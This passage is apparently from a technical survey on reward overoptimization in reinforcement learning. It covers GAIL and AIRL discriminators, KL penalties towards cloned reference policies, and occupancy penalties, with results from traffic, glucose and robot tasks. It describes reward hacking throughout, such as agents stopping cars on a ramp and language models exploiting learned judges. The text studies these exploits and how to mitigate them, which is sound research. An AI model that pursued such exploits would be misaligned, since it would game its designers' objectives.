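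Orsini and colleagues also found that an agent can do well without imitating. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so in tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls over, it rewards the robot for staying upright, whatever the discriminator has learned. In tasks with variable episode lengths, this reward did much better than the alternatives, but the advantage disappeared when they treated a finished episode as continuing in a special end state with its own learned reward. The accidental bonus for staying upright agreed with the true reward, so a plot of true return would have made its effect look like successful imitation.

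### What retraining changes

Retraining the discriminator takes no human time, unlike a round of preference labelling, but the corrections may not last. If the training data include only recent behaviour, an exploit disappears from the data once the agent stops using it, and its reward can rise again. Orsini and colleagues got the best results when they trained the discriminator on as much of the agent's past behaviour as possible, which fits this explanation.

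Failure therefore tends to appear as instability, and the proxy return is of little help in diagnosing it, as in online preference learning. When Orsini and colleagues started from a policy cloned from the demonstrations, it usually soon got worse, because it was being trained with an untrained discriminator and critic. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tuned a range of methods in one setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial ones. Those have since had mixed results, and adversarial methods often do as well or better.

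Even when training goes perfectly, GAIL's reward stops being informative. Once the agent matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere they go, so the reward there is a constant 0.69. A new agent trained on that frozen network would learn nothing from it on the expert's path, and elsewhere the output depends on old data and extrapolation. With preference-based rewards, by contrast, training new agents on them failed where labels were missing.

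### AIRL and the disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep a reward that a new agent could use. Their method, AIRL, builds the discriminator from two networks, $g$ and $h$, and the current policy:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a|s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. When the policy matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5 as before, but $f$ now equals the log-probability of the expert's action, so the information survives inside $f$.

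The two-part form addresses the problem that different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. If the expert always goes left around a wall to reach a goal, a reward for going left explains the demonstrations as well as a reward for being at the goal. If the wall moves, the reward for going left leads the policy into a dead end. The network $h$ is meant to capture the parts of the reward that relate to the route, while $g$, which depends only on the state, should capture the goal. After training, Fu and colleagues discard $h$ and train a new policy on $g$ alone.

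They tested this in a maze with a moved wall and on a four-legged ant with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. In the maze, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With the same method, the ant learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3, averaged over five runs, compared with about −44 for an older adversarial method and −58.8 for GAIL.

These results show that AIRL's reward carried over to a new body, but not that AIRL had recovered the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice the score with AIRL's reward. The GAIL figure comes from running the old policy on the new body, not from training a new agent on GAIL's discriminator, so the test doesn't compare the two rewards.

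AIRL's guarantee is also narrow. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates that AIRL can identify the reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state. HalfCheetah doesn't meet this condition because its reward includes a torque penalty, which depends on actions. In the original tests without transfer, AIRL scored 1,839.8 on HalfCheetah when its learned reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it couldn't, though the torque penalty may not explain the whole difference.

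The proof also requires that the environment link any two states by a chain in which neighbouring states share a possible predecessor. A chess piece that must move one square horizontally or vertically each turn violates this condition, because it alternates between black and white squares. A learned reward could add a bonus on black squares and subtract it on white ones without changing the best path. If the piece could later stand still, it would stop on a black square and collect the bonus forever.

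AIRL also depends on how the policy is trained. Orsini and colleagues found that putting $\pi(a|s)$ into the discriminator significantly hurt imitation, mainly because this change works badly with SAC, which learns from old experience. They did not test transfer, but *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies it with both SAC and a standard algorithm, and proposes a hybrid method to make transfer satisfactory.

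### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly support regularising the discriminator on hard tasks. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) found that training was unstable and performance worse without a gradient penalty. Both forms of the penalty it tested worked best with a weight of 10. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) informally observes that spectral normalisation seemed to help in general, and that weight regularisation seemed to help in its real-world experiment.

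*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) adds a regulariser to the discriminator of ISWBC, a 2023 method, and reports numerical results.

| Task | ISWBC | With regulariser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 82.5 | 88.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Walker2d | 73.9 | 78.4 |
| Ant | 66.8 | 71.4 |

The reported spreads are around 1 point, so the gains look real. But ISWBC uses its discriminator to weight recorded examples for cloning, and no agent optimises against it, so the gains provide little evidence about exploitation.

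Regularisers may not be enough when the agent's movements start far from the expert's. In *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the discriminator with a reward learned along paths that connect a humanoid's recent movements to expert ones. This reward can still guide the agent toward the expert's movements where the two sets don't overlap.

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, change how the discriminator's logit $x$ becomes a reward, without changing the discriminator itself. A language model generated 200 candidate formulas, and the best was $0.5\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,(\tanh x + 1)$. At a logit of −2, typical of near-random behaviour, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at a logit of 0, while the new formula's is about 1% of its own value there. On five MuJoCo tasks, all with a gradient penalty,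 the new formula's mean score was significantly higher than those of four older formulas, although its median was slightly below AIRL's.

Chirra and colleagues also compared regularisers on three small video games, using settings from Orsini and colleagues' 2021 study. GAIL scored 0.85 with no regulariser, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which had worked best overall in the 2021 study. These games have discrete actions, so the reversal may not apply to robots, but it suggests that a regulariser needs tuning for each kind of task. Orsini and colleagues tuned theirs by true return, which a designer with only demonstrations doesn't have. Chirra and colleagues chose their formula by the Wasserstein distance between the agent's recordings and the expert's, which needs no true reward.

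## KL penalties towards a policy learned from demonstrations

Demonstrations can restrain a policy that trains on a separate reward, such as one learned from preferences, as well as supply the reward itself, as in adversarial imitation. Engineers clone a policy from the demonstrations, freeze it as the reference, and penalise the agent's KL divergence from it while the agent trains on the proxy reward. Chakraborty and colleagues built REBEL on the premise that robots, unlike language models, have no sensible policy to stay close to. A cloned policy can serve as that reference when demonstrations are available.

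### The objective and its best policy

For a single decision, the objective is the average proxy reward minus the penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat R(a)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For each action the agent takes, a training program can subtract $\beta(\log\pi(a) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ from the reward as an estimate of the KL penalty. This shortcut is common in language models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

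The best policy for this objective has an exact formula. Writing the KL divergence as an average turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution, except that its values sum to some number $Z$ instead of 1. Dividing it by $Z$ gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

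$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(\hat R(a)/\beta\big)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives this derivation for language models, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof for finitely many options. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) states the formula for probability distributions in general, so it also covers continuous torques. When a robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, the same formula holds in each state, with the best achievable future return, minus future penalties, in place of the immediate reward.

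Training therefore reweights the actions that the reference policy already takes. One extra unit of proxy reward multiplies an action's probability, relative to the alternatives, by 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. *CriticHack* uses this formula to predict which failures of a robot arm will become more common.

If the reference never takes an action, the best policy never takes it either, however high its proxy reward. This protection mostly disappears in continuous control, because a normally distributed policy gives every possible torque some probability. Reweighting the reference also has drawbacks when the proxy is accurate. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that poor actions keep some weight and that the result depends heavily on the quality of the reference.

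### Choosing β

Suppose an action is a single number $a$, and the reference draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is $a$, and the true reward is $a - 0.25a^2$, so the proxy is nearly right for small actions and badly wrong for large ones. Multiplying the reference density by $e^{a/\beta}$ gives another normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $1/\beta$. If $m$ is the new mean, the average true reward changes by $m - 0.25m^2$ from its value under the reference.

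| β | Mean action | KL from the reference | Proxy gain | True gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | +2 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | +4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | +10 | −15 |

A KL penalty coefficient of 0.5 works best here. At 0.25 training does not improve the true return, and at 0.1 it makes the true return much worse, although the proxy return keeps improving. The true gain, as a function of the square root of the KL divergence, follows the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-$n$ sampling.

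The right $\beta$ depends on the error in the learned reward, which the designer doesn't know. If the true reward is $a - ca^2$, the best $\beta$ is $2c$. With $c = 0.05$, the best $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy that did badly in the last row of the table would gain 5.

Comparing pairs of actions drawn from the reference policy would hardly help to find $c$. For $c = 0.25$, the proxy misranks a pair only when the two actions sum to more than 4, which happens for 0.2% of pairs. For $c = 0.05$, it practically never misranks a pair. Agreement of 99.8% in one case and 100% in the other gives a designer almost no basis for choosing between two values of $\beta$ that differ by a factor of five.

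A good $\beta$ for one learned reward may also be wrong for the next, because $\beta$ has the same units as the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. When labels are few and consistent, the preference loss keeps widening the gaps between rewards, as Bai and colleagues showed in their work on STAR. Training the reward network for longer then weakens the penalty even if $\beta$ is fixed, unless the designer rescales the rewards.

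In experiments, researchers usually try several values of $\beta$ and compare true returns or gold scores, as Coste and colleagues did. When no true reward is available, the designer can train a policy at each value and ask people to compare the results. This requires more labels, but they cover the behaviour that stronger optimisation produces, about which the reference policy's behaviour gives no information.

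Sometimes no KL weight prevents overoptimization. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model against a learned judge with KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge used as the gold standard, the policies exploited the training judge in similar ways at every weight and with no penalty. A KL penalty can't distinguish good behaviour from an exploit equally close to the reference policy. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can also get an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference.

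### A fixed reference and a limit on each step

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already impose a limit similar to this penalty. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which the original GAIL used, bounds the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) replaces the bound with a simpler rule about the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the latest data. Once $\rho$ for a good action exceeds $1+\epsilon$, raising it further does not increase the objective in that update.

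These limits keep training stable, but they don't bound the policy's total movement. In the example above, a TRPO limit of 0.01 lets the mean action move by 0.14 per update. The mean action has passed its best value of 2 after 15 updates, and the policy is worse than the reference after 29. After 100 updates, the KL divergence from the starting policy is 100, even though the limits on the individual steps add up to only 1. Similarly, PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ can let an exploit's probability grow by about 20% per update, so an exploit that starts with a probability of 0.001 can dominate the policy after roughly 38 updates.

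A penalty towards a fixed reference has a resting point instead. With $\beta = 0.5$, the mean action settles at 2 however long training continues. Current methods for robots often use both, and *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts them in a single formula. For each action, the agent maximises

$$\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

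where $\hat A$, the advantage, estimates how much better the attempt went than usual. The first part compares the policy with its recent self, and the second compares it with a frozen policy cloned from demonstrations.

The optimal policy stays the same only while the reference is fixed. Lambert notes that an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run can serve as the reference. If engineers train to the optimum and use the result as the next reference, the exponent in the formula grows from $\hat R/\beta$ to $k\hat R/\beta$ after $k$ rounds. Five rounds at the ideal $\beta$ of 0.5 produce the same policy as one round at 0.1, which has a true loss of 15.

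### When the reference policy is too sure of itself

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that a KL penalty can ruin training through a fault in the reference. In continuous control, a cloned policy usually outputs a mean $\mu_0(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_0(s)$ for each torque. If the trained policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence for one torque is

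$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

Suppose the policy's standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the two means are 0.1 apart. The divergence is 0.5 if the reference's standard deviation is also 0.1, but 97.2 if it is 0.01. The reference contributes $(a-\mu_0)/\sigma_0^2$ to the penalty's slope, so an action 0.1 away from the reference mean gives a slope of 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. With a slope of 1,000, the critic's estimate of which action is better hardly affects the update.

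This wouldn't matter much if the reference policy's variance were small only near the demonstrations. But supervised cloning fits the variance only at demonstrated states, and the network extrapolates elsewhere. On a door-opening task with a simulated hand, Rudner and colleagues plotted the cloned policy's variance across states and found that it was small along the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them. So if a simulated cheetah enters a posture absent from the demonstrations, the cloned policy may put nearly all its probability on an arbitrary torque, and the penalty forces the agent to copy it.

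The usual fixes for overconfident networks didn't remove the problem. A bonus for randomness during cloning helped somewhat, but the variance was still lower away from the data, except in occasional small regions where it was high. Penalising large weights didn't correct this, and too strong a penalty made the variances fit poorly overall. In an ensemble of cloned policies, the variance still collapsed in some regions. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a normal one, so its penalty grows more slowly, but agents with a Laplace reference learned nothing meaningful on the hand tasks.

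Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, Rudner and colleagues gave the reference policy a fixed mean that achieved 60% of the best performance, and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. Smaller variances led to larger penalties and gradients, and the agent's return stagnated or collapsed. This isolates the effect of the variance's size, but it doesn't test a reference whose variance is lowest in unfamiliar states.

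The second experiment tested this pattern directly on the door task. The reference policies all had the same mean, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in how their variance depended on the state. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, the trained agents never got above 20% success, below the mean policy they were supposed to improve on, and eventually got worse. With a variance that increased away from the demonstrations, the agent succeeded nearly every time. The networks' variances already had a floor of about 0.01, so a floor alone is not enough to prevent the failure.

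### A reference that widens away from the data

The variance that worked came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an action by comparing a new state with all the demonstrated ones. It predicts almost the demonstrated action, with little variance, when the new state is close to a demonstrated one, and the variance rises to a preset level far from all the demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues call the model non-parametric because its capacity grows with the data instead of depending on a fixed set of network weights.

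The experiments covered three locomotion tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) and two hand tasks (turning a pen and opening a door), with six runs each. The locomotion tasks came with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps from a trained expert, and the hand tasks with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps. The new method did best on all three locomotion tasks and at least matched the other methods on both hand tasks. It reached a stable 90% success rate at opening the door after 100,000 simulator steps. AWAC, the strongest earlier method, needed four times as many steps, and most of the others learned nothing useful.

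On the locomotion tasks, BRAC (2019) is a particularly fair baseline because it ran with the same actor-critic algorithm and differed in using a neural network, rather than a Gaussian process, as its reference policy. BRAC learned more slowly and reached lower final performance. On HalfCheetah, the Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with all 15.

The method needs more computation because evaluating the reference policy requires comparing each state with the whole dataset. On HalfCheetah, a round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000. This is manageable for a handful of demonstrations, but the time grows with the square of the dataset's size. A policy that works from camera images would also need a sensible measure of how similar two images are.

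### A failure under the true reward

All these agents trained on the environment's own reward, which for the hand tasks was whether the agent had completed the task. They had no proxy to overoptimize, so their poor returns show that a KL penalty can damage learning even when the reward is correct. When true return drops under a KL penalty, the penalty itself may be the cause, and someone who assumes that the agent is exploiting the reward might raise $\beta$ and lower the return further.

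The remedy could also behave differently with a learned reward, which Rudner and colleagues did not test. In an unfamiliar state, the Gaussian process might have a standard deviation of 1. Moving the mean action by one unit then adds 0.5 to the KL divergence, compared with 5,000 for a cloned network with a standard deviation of 0.01. With the true reward, this weak penalty is useful because it lets the agent explore and find out what works. But a learned reward is least reliable in unfamiliar states, which is also where the penalty is weakest.

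The KL penalty still offers some protection because the reference policy has low variance near the demonstrations, which discourages the agent from leaving them for unfamiliar states. But the agent can still reach those states by accident. A designer with a learned reward could combine the Gaussian process reference with pessimistic reward estimates in unfamiliar states, so that the agent is free to recover but has little to gain from staying there.

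### Fine-tuning pretrained robot policies

Since then, it has become common to train large policies on demonstrations and fine-tune them with reinforcement learning. Many are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a short sequence of actions remains. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) showed that policy-gradient methods such as PPO can fine-tune diffusion policies reliably.

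The probability that a diffusion policy assigns to its final action sequence is hard to calculate, so *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) penalises the sum of the KL divergences of the individual denoising steps instead. These can be calculated because each step draws from a normal distribution. The sum is never smaller than the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained policies' final action sequences. Both policies take the variance of each step from the same preset schedule, so it can't collapse away from the data as Rudner and colleagues' cloned variances did, although the pretrained policy's means may still be poor there.

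Chen and colleagues used a reward learned from human preferences. In one simulated task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and a person labelled 1,024 pairs of images so that the robot would keep its pusher out of a forbidden corner. The reward therefore scores the position of the pusher and contains nothing about getting the block to the target. With a very large KL weight, the policy hardly changed. With a small one, it followed the learned reward but became much worse at the task. (Their printed objective adds the KL term to a quantity the policy maximises, but these results fit only a penalty.)

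This is overoptimization if the true reward includes both avoiding the corner and placing the block. The penalty helps because the reference policy preserves the part of the task that the learned reward omits. In the main result, fine-tuning kept the pusher out of the corner, while success fell only from 98% to 90%. The average attempt took 120 steps instead of 58, partly because the robot had to take a longer route. On two block-stacking tasks, where the preferences for centred and aligned blocks agreed with the original task, success rose from 88% to 92% and 96%. The KL weight had a less regular effect on these tasks, so the block-pushing result may not give much guidance for other tasks.

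Learned simulators create the same risk. *DiWA* (2025) trains a diffusion policy inside a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. The policy can exploit errors in these predictions and then fail on the real robot. To prevent this, *DiWA* adds a term that favours actions to which the frozen pretrained policy assigns high probability.

Elsewhere the penalty mainly speeds up learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions, on a simulator's task-progress reward. After 1 million steps, PPO with a KL penalty succeeded in 93% of familiar scenes and 77% of altered ones. PPO alone reached 75% and 64%, and needed 2 million steps to match the penalised version.

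They removed the penalty early. Its weight $\beta$ stayed constant for the first 100,000 steps, fell to zero by step 300,000 and remained there.

| Initial β | Familiar scenes | Altered scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 77% |
| 0.6, never reduced | 86% | 75% |

The trend suggests that a strong early penalty helps, but 0.6 was the largest value tested, and each configuration had only one or two training runs. A value of 0.1 did worse than no penalty, though this may be chance. The results also don't support using the same schedule with a learned reward. For the last 700,000 steps, only PPO's limit on individual updates constrained the policy, which would leave plenty of time for overoptimization if the reward were a proxy.

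Poyarkov and colleagues also reversed the direction of the penalty and used $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference's actions. Suppose the policy uses an exploit half the time. The usual direction gives a penalty of 2.8 if the reference used the exploit once in a thousand attempts, and 6.2 if it used it once in a million. The reversed direction gives about 0.7 in both cases, because it penalises the policy for abandoning the reference's normal behaviour and is almost unaffected by what the policy does instead. The reversed penalty suits an agent that should retain its demonstrated skills, but it is a weaker guard against exploits that are rare in the reference.

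Some recent methods have no penalty towards a reference policy. The objective in *RLinf-VLA* (2025), a framework for fine-tuning robot policies, limits each update but has no such penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent language-model work omits it too. According to Lambert, this may work because when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs tends to find one close to the starting policy. The evidence for that comes mainly from how well language models retain old skills, and is only weak evidence about whether they exploit a faulty reward.

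*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) also sets the KL weight to zero, although its robot policies train in a learned simulator on rewards from a vision-language model and could exploit errors in either. Training lasts only 20 to 50 update steps, and this short duration may partly substitute for a penalty.

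## Penalising changes in the states visited: traffic and glucose control

A KL penalty on actions can stay small while many slight differences in action add up to a very different outcome.

In a lane-keeping example, the reference driver's steering corrects 1% of the car's distance from the lane centre at each time step and adds a random sideways movement with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The car typically strays about 14 cm from the centre. A second driver steers the same way but drifts an extra 1 cm to the left per step. The KL divergence between the two drivers' actions is only 0.125 in every state. But the second car drifts left until the 1% correction cancels the extra movement, a metre from the centre, where its left wheels are over the line. After 500 steps, the KL divergence between the two distributions of positions is about 25.

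A stronger action penalty would prevent the drift, but it would also prevent harmless changes, such as steering in a different rhythm while keeping the car in the same places. A penalty on the occupancy measure targets the drift directly, because it compares how often the two policies visit each state.

### Hand-written proxies with known faults

Most tests of this idea use environments from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which defines nine proxy rewards with deliberate faults. In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes, based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses. Both have continuous actions, like a robot's torques. The other two environments have discrete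 actions. One is a pandemic simulator, where the agent tightens or relaxes social distancing, and the other is the video game Riverraid.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward dropped | Abrupt change in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
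| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health costs too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk and omits the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The average-speed proxy produced the clearest exploit. Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway, and each merge slows the traffic slightly. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the far more numerous highway cars kept moving, while the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

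Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Larger networks often got more proxy reward and less true reward. Other ways of making an agent more capable had similar effects. In traffic, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In Riverraid, longer training on the first proxy in the table eventually lowered the true reward, even though larger networks had not.

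They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. A detector based on the mean difference in actions gave a bad policy a higher score than a good one 53% of the time with the average-speed proxy, barely better than chance, and 89% of the time for the lane-change fault in a different road layout. These tests involved only 23 and 12 policies respectively, but the results fit the concern that distance between actions can miss a serious change in outcome.

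In the glucose environment, either the patient's health or the cost of treatment can be the true reward. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than was saved on emergency visits at $1,350 each. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) swaps the two, with the cost of insulin as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward. The results below use this version.

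These proxies are hand-written, so the results don't directly test learned rewards. The argument for extending them is that a learned reward that predicts well on its training behaviour correlates with the true reward there, as a good hand-written proxy does, and the theory below needs only that correlation. But the correlation must hold at each step, while preference labels compare whole clips. A network can rank clips correctly and still assign reward to the wrong moments, as the Atari reward networks of Ibarz and colleagues did. The only learned reward in these studies scores a language model's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues treat each answer as a single decision, so action and occupancy penalties are the same there. Neither they nor the follow-up study described below tested an occupancy penalty with a learned reward on a long control task.

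### A correlated proxy and a guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues define a good proxy by how it behaves under the reference policy. They standardise both rewards, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\hat R - \hat m}{\hat\sigma}\cdot\frac{R^* - m^*}{\sigma^*}\right] = r > 0$$

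where $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's occupancy measure, $\hat m$ and $m^*$ are the means, and $\hat\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ the standard deviations. The two rewards can differ by any amount in states the reference policy never visits. In ordinary driving, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, and nobody parks indefinitely on a ramp.

The value of $r$ therefore depends on whose driving supplies the data. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the average-speed proxy when they used a standard model of human drivers as the reference. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for the same kind of proxy, but they compared whole runs by agents that were learning the task.

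Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is narrower than overoptimization. If the reference policy's true return is 500 and training takes the learned policy's true return up to 900 and back down to 600, the learned policy has overoptimized the proxy but has not reward hacked, because it still beats the reference.

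Let $\hat g$ be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the reference, in standard deviations, and $g$ the same for the true reward. Provided the policy visits nothing that the reference never visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\hat g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}})}\Big)$$

The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in the occupancy measure shifts the mean of any quantity with variance $v$ by at most $\sqrt{v\chi^2}$. The remainder therefore accounts for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

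With $r = 0.8$, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1 has a true gain of at least 0.5. For the same proxy gain at a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

A weaker correlation $r$ requires a larger chi-squared divergence to guarantee the same true gain. The bound never exceeds $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so guaranteeing a true gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 2.5 when $r = 0.9$ and at least 42 when $r = 0.3$.

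### From the bound to an algorithm

Dropping the constants from the bound gives an objective that a program can optimise. If $J$ here stands for average reward per step, it is

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\hat R}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\rho^\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Suppose a car is stopped on the ramp 0.01% of the time under human driving and 10% of the time under the trained policy. This adds about 100 to the chi-squared divergence, so its square root is about 10. The same change adds only 0.7 to the KL divergence between the occupancy measures.

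Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a neural network policy in a traffic simulator, so the algorithm estimates the ratio $\rho^\pi/\rho_{\text{ref}}$ with a discriminator, as in GAIL. Each round of the algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator.
2. A discriminator $d(s,a)$ trains to distinguish its behaviour from the reference policy's. The best possible $d$ is the logarithm of the ratio.
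3. The program estimates the chi-squared divergence as the average of $e^{d}-1$ over the current policy's behaviour.
4. The policy trains with PPO on the adjusted reward $\hat R - \lambda e^{d}/\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

In the ramp example, the ratio for a stopped car is 1,000 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 10, so the agent loses $100\lambda$ for every step the car is stopped. Unlike a GAIL agent, ORPO's agent also receives the proxy reward, so it can earn more by improving on the reference policy.

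### Comparing the penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested action and occupancy penalties, each with KL and chi-squared divergence. They also tried occupancy penalties based only on states, which the theorem covers if the reward doesn't depend on the action. In the small gridworld test, a robot should water tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

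| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
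| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Glucose control gives the strongest evidence for occupancy penalties. Neither action penalty improved on the reference policy, while the state-action chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by comparing two policies that give similar insulin doses. One gives slightly less each time to save money, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. An action penalty compares only the doses, so it stays small, while an occupancy penalty also accounts for the change in glucose levels.

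In traffic, the choice between action and occupancy penalties mattered much less. The action penalties achieved nearly 90% of the gain from the best occupancy penalty. Penalising only states was unreliable. The KL version of that penalty had a standard deviation of 22.6 across runs, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker than the evidence for penalising occupancy rather than actions. Chi-squared did much better in the gridworld but only slightly better in glucose control, and the best pandemic result used KL. On the language-model task, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference smaller than KL's spread of 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may matter more in practice than the best score.

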